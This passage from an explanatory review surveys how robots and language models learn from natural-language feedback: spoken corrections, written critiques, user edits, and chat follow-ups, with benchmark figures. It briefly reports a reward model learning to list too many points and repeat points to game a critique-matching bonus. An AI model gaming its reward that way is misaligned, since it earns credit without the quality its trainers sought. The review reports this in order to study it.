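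This kind of failure is common. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, sorted the failures of two vision-language-action models on simulated household tasks by cause. About half were misunderstandings. For example, a robot asked for the middle bowl in a row on the table took the bowl in the middle of its camera image. In just under a quarter of the failures, the robot picked the wrong object even though the instruction named the right one. In another 22% to 23%, it went to the right object but moved the wrong distance or with the wrong force. In the rest, it finished the first step and abandoned the second.

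Kwon and colleagues then tried to fix the errors of distance and force with a single sentence. A language model turns a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into a small nudge, which the system adds to the robot's movements at that point, so the robot itself doesn't have to interpret the sentence. After the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, the arm picked up and placed a familiar object in 10 of 30 trials without the nudges and in all 30 with them. It failed every time at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a nudge.

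Spoken corrections may still help with long tasks despite those failures. A nudge can't express "the other bowl" or a plan for folding a shirt, but a robot that follows commands could at least receive such a correction. The experiment also supports OLAF's case for retraining. The nudge is the same every time, and when the researchers applied one to all 50 attempts at a simulated microwave task, it turned five of the nine failures into successes but eight of the 41 successes into failures.

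Sometimes a robot has the skill for the next step but doesn't start it. In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 500 moments in simulation when a robot had stalled partway through a task. With its original instruction, the robot completed the next step in about 3% of attempts. An instruction that named that step raised the figure to about 13%. Rewording the original instruction made almost no difference, so the benefit came from what the new instruction told the robot to do.

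The increase is more than fourfold, but the robot still failed in about 87% of attempts after receiving the right instruction. The same models succeed in roughly 80% to 86% of attempts when they perform a single skill from a normal starting position. A stalled robot may be in an awkward position where a familiar skill no longer works, but the experiment doesn't distinguish this from a failure to understand the instruction.

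### What newer robots do with corrections

π0.7 uses the same division of work as *Yell At Your Robot*, but its low-level policy learned from many robots and tasks. When the researchers asked it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it did part of the job after a few false starts. According to Physical Intelligence, it did much better when a person talked it through the steps. Earlier models performed very poorly even with this coaching, because they couldn't follow the instructions well enough.

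Ai and colleagues then trained a high-level policy on the coaching sessions. On five tasks, the robot working alone roughly matched its performance with a live coach, without anyone having to record new demonstrations by remote control. The 2024 robot also came close to its coached performance after retraining. In both cases, the low-level policy seems to limit performance, but that limit is now much higher. π0.7 succeeds in 60% to 80% of attempts at unfamiliar tasks, and often more than 90% at familiar ones. The researchers caution that their training data is so large that they can't be sure which tasks are new to the robot.

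The 2024 finding that GPT-4V was a poor source of commands also looks out of date. Tao and colleagues had a recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, choose the next step from camera images, and it achieved 91% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought to stalled robots. It had an easier job than GPT-4V, though, because it chose from a short list of the steps in each task, while GPT-4V chose from 50 commands.

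The coach was less helpful when it was present all the time. With constant coaching, the robot completed 28.7% of the attempts it had failed alone, but overall success fell from 47.4% to 41.9%, so the coach must have spoiled many attempts that would have succeeded. Tao and colleagues got better results by keeping only the successful coached attempts, replacing the coach's instructions with the original task instruction, and retraining the robot on them. OLAF changes the recorded action instead of the instruction.

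The retrained robot succeeded in 56.8% of attempts without a coach. The rate was 59.3% if the coach that helped produce the recordings had read a text description of the objects and the robot instead of looking at camera images. Training on the robot's own unaided successes gave 51.9%. Extra human demonstrations gave 49.4%, but they probably came from the same collection the robot had already learned from. All these tests took place in simulation, and a person might coach differently.

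Language models still have trouble judging how far a robot should move. Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to watch the failed attempts and write its own corrections, but none of them made an attempt succeed. They also cite a test in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly and often seemed to understand the task but misjudged things like how high to lift an object. OLAF largely avoided this problem by offering GPT-4 fixed-size steps, so the model only had to choose the direction.

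People still correct robots by hand for precise movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, had experts take over by remote control when a robot made a mistake, and combined these corrections with reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts. Successes per hour more than doubled for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and the failure rate fell by about half.

Corrections account for only part of the improvement. In one test with T-shirts and shorts, the robot's successes per hour rose by 50% when it learned only from its own attempts. Amin and colleagues explain that a person taking over disrupts the robot's work, and that even experts correct inconsistently and can't teach subtle qualities such as speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and leave finer improvements to practice.

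Their training method nevertheless treats every human correction as a good action. *BEE* (2026) instead predicts how consistently people would correct each part of a movement. The robot stays close to the human correction where people are consistent and has more freedom where they vary. It succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods.

Corrections by hand can also make spoken ones more useful. *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (2025) automatically pairs each correction by hand with a matching command in words, and trains the robot on both. The training data for π0.7 includes human takeovers, as well as recordings of the robots that Amin and colleagues had trained, so some of the movements people can now ask for in words may have started as corrections by hand.

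## Written critiques as training data for language models

OLAF turned a spoken remark into a new movement for a robot to imitate. A language model can produce its own training examples in a similar way, because both its outputs and users' critiques are text. If a user writes that a summary leaves out the main point, the model can write a better summary and then be trained on it.

Developers have trained language models on comparisons more often than on written critiques. A reward model learns to predict people's choices, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Writing a critique takes longer than choosing between two outputs, and most training methods discard part of the critique.

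### Turning a critique into a better summary

The first version of Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) comes from Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tested it with 5,000 critiques instead of 100. The larger study had five steps:

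1. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 writes a summary of a post from Reddit.
2. A person writes a critique of the summary's most important shortcoming.
3. The model receives the post, the summary and the critique, and writes five revisions.
4. For each revision, the model answers whether it improves on the original in the way the critique asks. The researchers put this question in five wordings and keep the revision with the highest average probability of a "yes".
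5. The researchers fine-tune a model on the chosen revisions. This means training it further to produce each revision when it sees only the post.

Once trained, the model needs no critiques. Ideally, the model in step 5 is the one that wrote the first summary, so that the process can repeat. The researchers trained plain GPT-3 instead, because OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning for the instruction-tuned version. Small tests of repeating the process, with 200 or 300 critiques in total, gave mixed results.

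Step 3 works only if the model can act on a critique. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-3 models of four sizes a sentence with up to ten offensive words and told them to remove up to three of them and change nothing else. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time. The next largest, with 6.7 billion, did so 8.2% of the time, and the two smallest stayed below 2%. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are of historical interest.

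### How much the critiques helped

In the 2022 study, GPT-3 trained on only 100 critiques wrote summaries that evaluators preferred to human ones 51% of the time. The evaluators were the researchers themselves, who had also written the critiques, and the human summaries were ones that Reddit users had added to their own posts. The 2023 study hired outside annotators, who also wrote better summaries for the comparison. With 100 critiques, the win rate was 19.6%, no higher than after training on the same number of summaries without critiques.

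With 5,000 examples of each kind of feedback, the results were as follows.

| What the system learned from | Summaries generated for each one used | Preferred to human summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques (ILF) | 1 | 36.0% |
| Summaries written by people | 1 | 35.4% |
| Comparisons | 64 | 45.1% |
| Critiques and comparisons | 64 | 50.8% |

The comparisons were used to train a reward model, which then picked the best of 64 summaries. This gave the comparison method the advantage of much more computation. Annotators spent about 62 seconds on each comparison and 183 seconds on each critique, so 5,000 comparisons take about 85 hours and 5,000 critiques about 254. The study doesn't show how the two methods would compare with equal annotator time and equal computation.

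The last two rows are a fairer test of what critiques add, because both systems used the same reward model to pick from 64 summaries. The system trained with critiques did 5.7 points better. However, the third row used the instruction-tuned model, while the fourth used plain GPT-3 after fine-tuning, which helps even without critiques. In a separate evaluation, the instruction-tuned model won 22.5% of the time. Plain GPT-3 won 27.3% of the time after training on that model's uncriticised summaries and 31.3% after training on the revisions, so more than half of the improvement over the instruction-tuned model needed no critique.

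Scheurer and colleagues also found that evaluators preferred the model's revisions to the original summaries 59.4% of the time when it revised without a critique, and 63.9% of the time when it had one. Picking the best of five revisions written with the critique raised the rate to 69.1%. Of the 19 points above an even split, about nine came from rewriting alone, between four and five from the critique, and five from choosing among five revisions.

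The revision the model picked beat a random one 56% of the time, but the longest revision did so 65% of the time. Longer revisions probably did well because 77% of the critiques were about missing information.

Part of the benefit may also come from training the model on text close to its own style. Evaluators much preferred the human summaries to the revisions, but training on the human summaries did not produce a better model. The revisions were easier for GPT-3 to predict, so it may have learned to imitate them more accurately.

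### When the words clearly mattered

Research on programming provides stronger evidence for the critiques themselves. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), people explained what was wrong with short Python programs, and a model with 6.1 billion parameters wrote repairs. Automatic tests then determined which repairs to keep, so the selection didn't depend on a model judging its own work.

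Training on these repairs raised the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt by 10 percentage points, and it worked better than training on repairs that people had written. This fits the explanation that models learn well from text in their own style, but the model that wrote the repairs had learned from human-written repairs.

To check that the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers gave the model critiques of unrelated programs. Before any training on repairs, 2.0% of its repairs passed the tests with the right critique and 0.4% with an unrelated one. Critiques from a language model led to far lower pass rates than critiques from people, so a stronger model writing the critiques can't explain the gain. The human data was expensive, because each example, with a critique and a repair, took 27 minutes on average and cost $23.

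### What each conversion loses

Suppose a woman asks on Reddit whether to lend her brother money, and the model's summary of her post leaves out that he never repaid the last loan. If a critic points out the omission, the training data could preserve that critique in several forms.

| What the system keeps | In the example | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The summary and the critique | "It doesn't mention that he never repaid the last loan" | Nothing the critic wrote |
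| The revision | A summary that mentions the unpaid loan | What was wrong with the first summary |
| A pair | The revision is better than the first summary | Which of the differences made it better |
| A score | The first summary gets 0.6 | What was wrong and how to fix it |

In ILF, the model trained on the revision isn't given the critique or the original. It can learn that good summaries mention unpaid loans, but not that this was the important change. If the revision also replaced "brother" with "sibling", the model learns that as well. A pair includes both versions, so the system can find the differences but can't tell which difference the critic wanted, and with only a score it can't find the differences at all.

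In their September 2026 survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues order training methods by how much of the language they keep. Methods that train on the full critique keep the most, followed by methods that use written judgements to choose which of a model's outputs to train on, methods that score each step of an answer, and methods that reduce everything to a single preference.

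Keeping more of the language in feedback doesn't always lead to better results. According to Tayal and colleagues, scoring each step works much better than scoring only the final answer, even though neither method keeps the words. A score for each step at least shows where the mistake is. Tayal and colleagues also argue that reducing feedback to preferences is increasingly worthwhile, because language models can now supply preferences in large numbers. A model trained on full critiques may also learn to follow mistaken ones.

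Scheurer and colleagues found an early example of this tradeoff. They trained one version of GPT-3 to write both the critique and the revision. Its summaries beat human ones only 26.1% of the time, compared with 36.0% for a version trained to write only the revision. They suspect that writing both was too difficult for the model, or that it needed more data.

### Learning from edits as pairs

Users of writing assistants often correct a draft without saying why. An employee who answers complaints might let a model draft each reply and then fix a few sentences. The edited reply may still not be very good, so treating it as the ideal answer would be a mistake. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) assume only that the edit is better than the draft, and train the model on that pair.

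They measure how useful an edit is by how far it closes the gap between the draft and the best possible reply:

$$R(\text{edit}) - R(\text{draft}) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(R(\text{best}) - R(\text{draft})\big)$$

Here R is the user's reward function, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If the draft has a reward of 4, the edit 7 and the best reply 10, the edit closes half the gap, so α can be as high as 0.5. The system can learn without being given α.

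This definition implies a limit on how far the system's drafts fall short of the best replies. If α is 0.5, each draft's shortfall is at most twice the user's improvement. Each edit also reveals an error in the system's scores, because the system showed the reply it ranked highest and so had ranked its draft above the edited version. As it learns to rank such pairs correctly, both the errors and the average shortfall shrink. Edits that make the draft worse loosen the limit but don't invalidate it. In practice, a language model can't search every possible reply for the one it ranks highest, so it samples at most a few.

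When a user edits a model's output, she creates the better option herself, as someone does when pushing a robot arm to correct it. The edit is nearly always meant to be the better version, so almost all the information is in the text she supplied, not in the label showing which version is preferred.

Tucker and colleagues tested the method with simulated users. For each draft, an "expert" language model wrote five alternatives, and the simulated user returned the first that was better than the draft. A baseline model learned from error-free comparisons between two of its own outputs, using the same training algorithm. GPT-4 compared each trained model's outputs with the untrained model's. On summaries, the model that learned from improved drafts beat the untrained model 67% of the time, and the one that learned from comparisons beat it 56% of the time. On a chat assistant task, the figures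 were 59% and 54%.

The method also tolerated noise. In a version where more than 35% of the summary pairs were ranked in the wrong order by the end of training, the win rate was still 67%.

Much of the advantage probably comes from the expert model that simulated the users. It had already trained on human preferences for the same task, so the model learning from its corrections saw text from a better writer, while the model learning from choices between two options saw only its own attempts. This would be a legitimate advantage with real users who write better than the model. However, the simulated users rewrote the whole text in these tests. The model still learned when they replaced only the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of a summary, but the win rates don't show whether such small edits would beat choices between two options.

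The main practical advantage is that these pairs require no extra work from people, who edit drafts anyway. The same is true of the messages people send in ordinary chats.

### Training on the critique itself

A later method keeps the whole critique. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that the critiques "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both become a score of 0.8, though they call for opposite changes. Their feedback-conditional policy learns which answers receive which critiques. After training, a user asks it for the kind of answer that would receive praise.

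In the first stage of training, the model sees a question together with a critique, and learns to produce the answer that received the critique. It trains on bad answers as well as good ones. If an answer was "incoherent and incomplete", the model learns to write such an answer when it sees those words. The policy it is aiming for is

$$\pi(o \mid x, c) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, o)$$

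where x is the question, o an answer and c a critique. The first factor is the chance that the original model would give the answer. The second is the chance that the answer would receive the critique.

Suppose the original model gives a long correct answer 60% of the time, a short correct one 10% and a wrong one 30%. A critic would call these answers "correct and concise" with probabilities of 0.05, 0.8 and 0.01. Multiplying each answer's two probabilities gives 0.03, 0.08 and 0.003, and dividing by their total makes them sum to 1. When the user asks for an answer that is "correct and concise", the probability of the short correct answer rises from 10% to 71%.

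In the second stage, the model answers new questions while aiming for a positive critique. A critic then critiques each answer, and the model trains on the answer paired with the critic's critique instead of the one it was aiming for. If the model aimed for "clear and correct" but the critic found an error, it learns to associate the answer with that criticism.

Luo and colleagues tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-5-nano wrote the critiques and also scored every answer. They used the scores to train the comparison models with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks.

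| Training | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Critiques, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Scores (best GRPO result) | 38.4% | 47.5% |
| Critiques, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

Training on critiques raised maths accuracy by 11.7 points, but training on scores from the same critic raised it by 11.4, so the improvement doesn't depend on keeping the words. The 0.3-point difference is small compared with the effect of other settings. Making four updates for each batch of answers instead of one raised the new method's accuracy from 35.3% with the default settings to 38.7%.

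The model learned what the words in the critiques meant. On one maths benchmark, it scored 68.5% when the requested critique was positive and 17.1% when the critique was negative. When the critique mentioned unnecessary code, 74.3% of its answers contained code. By contrast, the GPT-3 model of similar size could rarely remove the right offensive words, although it had no special training for that task.

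Training also relied on scores and correct answers more than the paper's title suggests. For the first stage, the researchers kept only questions that the model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and took one answer of each kind. They then used GPT-5-nano's scores to select the positive critiques that the model would aim for. They had to filter those critiques further because requests for concise answers made the answers progressively shorter and destabilized training.

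The value of written critiques is hard to show in maths, because correctness matters most and a score captures it well. Luo and colleagues chose maths because score-based methods are especially strong there, so matching them is still a respectable result. Critiques may help more in tasks like writing, where an answer can be good in one way and bad in another.

How the critiques are used in training also matters. When the researchers used the same critiques to teach a model to critique answers, its accuracy in maths fell to 9.1%. This approach can work with detailed critiques, but these were short and general.

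### Teaching a judge to give the right reasons

Critiques can also improve reward models, which judge outputs. Many newer reward models read two answers, write a critique of them and choose the better one. Developers usually train these models by rewarding choices that match a person's. Since there are only two options, a model can often choose correctly for a bad reason.

In one example, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model correctly prefers the first, but its written explanation describes both as accurate and the first as better organised. The human critic preferred the first because the second contains historical errors. Ordinary training would give the model full reward even though it missed those errors.

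Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that models often make the correct choice but give a flawed critique. This happened in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those by a specialised model with 7 billion parameters. On maths problems, correct answers rarely came from invalid reasoning, because the answers are much harder to guess.

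Their solution is to pay a bonus for good reasons. GPT-5-mini extracts the main points from the human critique and from the model's, and measures how well they match. The reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{wrong choice} \\ 1 & \text{right choice, poor match} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{right choice, good match} \end{cases}$$

where λ sets the size of the bonus. (Output in the wrong format gets −1.) A match is good if its F1 score is above 0.5. This score combines the share of the model's points that the person also made with the share of the person's points that the model found. If the person made two points and the model made three, including both of hers, the score is 0.8. If the model lists eight points to find the same two, the score falls to 0.4 and it gets no bonus.

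An earlier version counted only how many of the person's points the model found, and the model learned to write far too many points. Later, models earned bonuses by repeating the same point, so the researchers told GPT-5-mini to check for repetition.

Human critiques were available for only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs. For the rest, a second model, MetaRM, predicts the bonus. MetaRM is trained on the pairs with human critiques throughout the reward model's training, because the reward model's own critiques change. Without MetaRM, giving the bonus only on pairs with human critiques produced worse results than giving no bonus.

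The table shows average accuracy across seven benchmarks for reward models that all started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| RM-R1, an earlier model | 57.6% |
| RRM, an earlier model | 58.9% |
| New training data, no bonus for critiques | 61.6% |
| New training data, with the bonus | 63.4% |

The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the last row, but that row's seven benchmark scores average 63.4%. Most of the lead over the earlier models therefore comes from other parts of the training, with about 1.9 points from the critiques. The bonus improved results on all seven benchmarks, although the human critiques came from the dataset behind only one of them.

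A small test suggests that GPT-5-mini relied on the human critiques to recognise good reasons rather than supplying the useful information itself, even though it is a much stronger model than the one in training. The researchers labelled 49 critiques as correct or flawed by hand. GPT-5-mini agreed with the labels 49% of the time when it judged the critiques on its own, and 86% of the time when it compared them with human critiques. The extra computation added a modest 26% to the time for each training step.

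The critiques made more difference when Wang and colleagues used the reward models to train chatbots. Averaged over four AI judges, the chatbot trained with the bonus reward model won 52.3% of its contests against the chatbot trained without the bonus and lost 39.4%, even though its answers were shorter. Gemini 2.5 Pro also revised programs using only the critiques from one reward model or the other. It produced correct programs 87.2% of the time with critiques from the model with the bonus, and 82.3% of the time with critiques from the model without it. The programs and the editor were the same, so the difference came from the better critiques.

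A reward model of this kind also learns what the people who wrote its critiques care about. Wang and colleagues warn that the critiques they used may not reflect the views of people from other regions or cultures, who may prefer the same answer for different reasons or a different answer.

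## Learning from what users say next in a chat

Unlike the paid annotators who critiqued summaries, chatbot users write corrections without being asked. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether water is wet and tells it to answer YES or NO. It replies "YES, water is wet", and she types "I said YES or NO only". Developers have rarely trained on such messages, partly because nothing marks them as corrections.

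### How often users say what to change

Much of the research uses WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify the users' messages. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 27% returned to an earlier request with a clarification or feedback, 5% repeated a request without adding anything, and 1% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages returned to an earlier request with feedback.

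Other counts of the same data differ widely. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, used GPT-4 to look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction and found them in only 12.8% of WildChat's 148,715 multi-turn conversations. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the second message of 30. The hand-read sample was small, and GPT-4 agreed only moderately with human readers about dissatisfaction. Feedback can also be hard to distinguish from a new request. "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" may be a complaint about the first plot or just the next thing the user wants.

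Few corrections explain how to fix the problem. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website where people try out and compare chatbots. They found 101 pieces of feedback:

| What the user did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for clarification | 24 |
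| Pointed out an error and gave information about it | 18 |
| Pointed out an error without details | 13 |
| Praised the answer | 9 |

Automatic detection adds more noise. When a language model searched the same conversations for feedback, it flagged 134 passages, but only 58 matched what the human reader had marked.

Still, messages like these are plentiful compared with button clicks and rankings. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 1% to 3% of users click on feedback buttons or rank answers when a chatbot invites them to.

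### Rescoring an answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on users' follow-up messages without first deciding which ones are corrections. A language model can often fix an answer once it is given the user's complaint, and their method relies on this.

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. After the user replies, the system goes back to the answer it has already given and calculates the probability of each token again. This time the prompt also contains the follow-up, with a note telling the model to use this future message to guide its answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. The learning signal for each token is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

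$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here x is the conversation up to the user's request, o is her follow-up, y_i is the i-th token of the answer, and y_{<i} is the part of the answer before it.

Suppose the model originally gave a comma after "YES" a probability of 0.30. With "I said YES or NO only" in the prompt, the model is more likely to stop after "YES", and the comma's probability falls to 0.03. The comma's signal is log(0.03/0.30), or about −2.3, so training makes it less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.60 to 0.75, its signal is about +0.22, and training makes it slightly more likely.

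On average, these updates move the model towards how it would have answered if it had known what the user would say next. This is called self-distillation because the teacher is the same model with extra information, rather than a stronger model as in ordinary distillation.

The signal can pick out the words that the follow-up is about. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" receive large penalties. A preference pair made from the old and new emails wouldn't single out those words. If the user instead asks "What is 27*4?", the email's probabilities barely change, so the model learns almost nothing. The method can therefore work without a separate step to find the corrections, although the evidence for this is a set of 24 illustrative exchanges.

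Penalties can be much larger than rewards. A token's probability can rise from 0.30 only to 1, a signal of +1.2, but the signal has no lower limit. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who describe a similar system in *OpenClaw-RL*, found that extreme values can destabilise training. For chat assistants, they cap the signal at 1 in either direction, so −2.3 would count as −1.

### Does the signal track what the user wants?

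Kleine Buening and colleagues also derive a link between this signal and the user's hidden reward function, r. Averaged over the follow-ups an answer might receive, the signal for the whole answer is

$$\mathbb{E}_o\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = r(x, y) - \log Z(x, y)$$

where Z is a normalising term. The result depends on two main assumptions:

- The user chooses her follow-up roughly rationally, as in Jeon and colleagues' account of feedback, according to the reward she expects from continuing the conversation with it.
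- The model treats the follow-up as evidence and applies Bayes' rule, so that π(y | x, o) is proportional to π(y | x) times the probability of receiving that follow-up after answer y.

The proof also assumes that the reward for an answer is the average over its possible follow-ups. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the assumptions idealised and offer the result as an interpretation.

Even as an interpretation, it is weak, because Z depends on the answer and can cancel the reward. If the reward for one answer rose by five points whatever the user said next, log Z would also rise by five and the signal would stay the same.

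The second assumption is a bigger problem because it can lead training to reinforce the answers users complain about. Suppose the model gives long and short answers equally often, and the user complains after 60% of the long ones and 1% of the short ones. Under Bayes' rule, a complaint makes it 98% likely that the answer was long, so the long answer would get a positive signal. Luo and colleagues' feedback-conditional policy uses the same formula, and it does produce bad answers when the requested critique is negative. The method here avoids this because the note tells the model to use the follow-up as guidance, not to guess which answer provoked it. The method therefore has to be justified by experiments.

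### Training on 14,000 real conversations

The researchers trained four models on WildFeedback, the part of WildChat in which Shi and colleagues had found feedback. The roughly 14,000 conversations that include a follow-up yielded around 50,000 exchanges. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the four models rescored text they hadn't written. The method was designed for models that learn from their own answers, as a deployed chatbot would.

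In the table, AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model picks the tested model's answers over a reference model's, adjusted for length. IFEval checks whether answers follow explicit instructions. The last column is the hard-prompt part of ArenaHard-v2, which covers maths and coding. Each cell shows the score before and after training.

| Model and conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts |
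|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered WildChat | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT, WildFeedback | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO, WildFeedback | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Qwen3-8B also improved at creative writing and on a knowledge test. Most of the gains are small, and the paper gives no margins of error, so some may be due to chance. With a random sample of WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B kept about half its gains on the first two tests and got slightly worse at maths and coding. That is still a fairly good result for data in which most messages are not corrections.

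Qwen3-4B had by far the largest gain on AlpacaEval, but its maths and coding score fell by 1.2 points. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret follow-ups less reliably. This may explain the loss, but it makes the large gain harder to understand. They chose the learning rate by trying four values on this model, which may have helped its results.

### The missing comparison with preference pairs

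The only other training method in the study was plain fine-tuning, in which Qwen3-4B learned to imitate the answers in the dataset. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. This was a weak baseline, because some of the answers came from older models and many had drawn complaints. The researchers did not train any model on preference pairs from the same conversations, although Shi and colleagues had built WildFeedback for that purpose. The results therefore show that models can learn something from follow-ups, but not that they learn more from rescoring tokens than from preference pairs.

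Results from other models trained on pairs don't settle the question. *DRIFT* also takes its pairs from WildFeedback. The rejected answer is one a user complained about, and the preferred answer is a new one the model writes after seeing the complaint. Training on these pairs raised Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 39.7% to 42.7%. This 3-point gain is close to the 2.6 points for Qwen3-8B, but the two models had different starting scores.

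The score depends heavily on how the pairs are built. It fell to 29.0% when Wang and colleagues treated old answers that had satisfied users as better than the model's own. It reached 42.1% when they used only 491 pairs in which a user was dissatisfied at first and satisfied after a revision. A fair test of rescoring would have to use the better kinds of pair.

Much of the gain from such pairs may not depend on user feedback. Shi and colleagues had a model write the preferred answer in each pair after reading a summary of what the user seemed to want. Training on these pairs raised Qwen 2 from 28.7% to 42.6% on AlpacaEval. But pairs made without user feedback, with GPT-4 choosing the best of several answers, raised it to 38.3%. When GPT-4 wrote the answers for both kinds of pairs, those made without user feedback did slightly better, at 40.6% against 39.4%.

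Jin and colleagues isolated the effect of the users' words by having Llama-3.1-8B rewrite unsatisfactory answers either after reading the follow-up or from scratch. They then trained the model on pairs of old and new answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Suits the particular user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 32.5% |
| Rewrites from scratch | 34.7% | 46.3% |
| Rewrites using the follow-up | 35.2% | 52.0% |

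For the last column, a judge model compared the new answers with ChatGPT's original ones after reading each user's earlier conversations. The follow-ups made a clear difference on this personal test but almost none on the general one, which makes sense because the general test doesn't measure whether a model has learned what particular people like. AlpacaEval may therefore also understate how much models learn from rescoring.

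However, Jin and colleagues relied heavily on reward models to filter out bad rewrites and low-quality data. Without this filtering, the gain from using follow-ups shrank from 17.7 points to 3.3 on standard tests, and from 23.4 to 2.5 on the personal one. Rescoring seems to work better on unfiltered conversations, although its gains were small to begin with.

### When a follow-up changes the request

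A follow-up can also ask for something that wasn't in the original request. Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, with and without the complaint in view. They then trained older models to give these answers to the original requests. With WildChat data, using the complaint raised Vicuna-7B's score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 6.4 to 6.9 out of 10. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users, its score fell from 28.0 to 23.4, and Mistral-7B's fell much further, from 51.7 to 31.8.

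One of their explanations is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow them less closely. This fits another of their tests, in which a reward model compared the two kinds of new answer on the LMSYS conversations. The answers that used the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was also given the complaint, but only 19% when it was given just the original request. They had moved away from the original request towards what the user asked for later.

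Rescoring could cause the same problem. The correction "I said YES or NO only" repeats an instruction from the original request, so it is safe to learn from. But a request to make an email more formal may apply only to that email, and it is unclear whether it should affect future chats. The models trained by rescoring improved on IFEval, so there is no sign that they became worse at following instructions.

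### Words against a score from the same reply

*OpenClaw-RL* includes the most direct test of whether the words themselves help. A judge model reads each user reply and gives a score of +1, −1 or 0 based on whether the user seems satisfied. If the reply contains a usable correction, the judge also writes a short hint, such as what the assistant should have checked first. The assistant then rescores its answer with the hint in the prompt.

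The researchers simulated three users with fixed wishes. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look like AI writing, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. They counted how many conversations the assistant needed before its first reply met the user's wishes three times in a row.

| What the assistant learned from | Conversations needed (average) |
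|---|---|
| Hints alone | 29.7 |
| Scores alone | 14.1 |
| Both | 10.3 |

Scores alone worked about twice as fast as words alone. Wang and colleagues explain that a hint carries more information than a score, but many replies, such as "Thanks, looks good", provide only a score. The task also suited scores, because each user had one simple wish that the assistant could find by trial and error. For example, the teaching assistant was satisfied by any grading of at least 100 tokens.

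The combination worked best, so the hints added something that the scores lacked. The choice of hints also mattered. In a version with a larger model, choosing hints at random took 16.1 conversations, no better than the 15.8 for scores alone, while choosing hints that changed the assistant's likely wording less took about 12.5. Training was not essential for users like these, since two systems that stored notes about them instead of changing the model needed 14.5 and 14.9 conversations.

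These results don't apply directly to Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, which uses the follow-up unchanged and can reinforce an answer after praise. But they suggest that the method might learn faster with a score added. *WildReward* (2026) instead keeps only a score, grading each reply on a five-point satisfaction scale.

### Feedback that matches the answer

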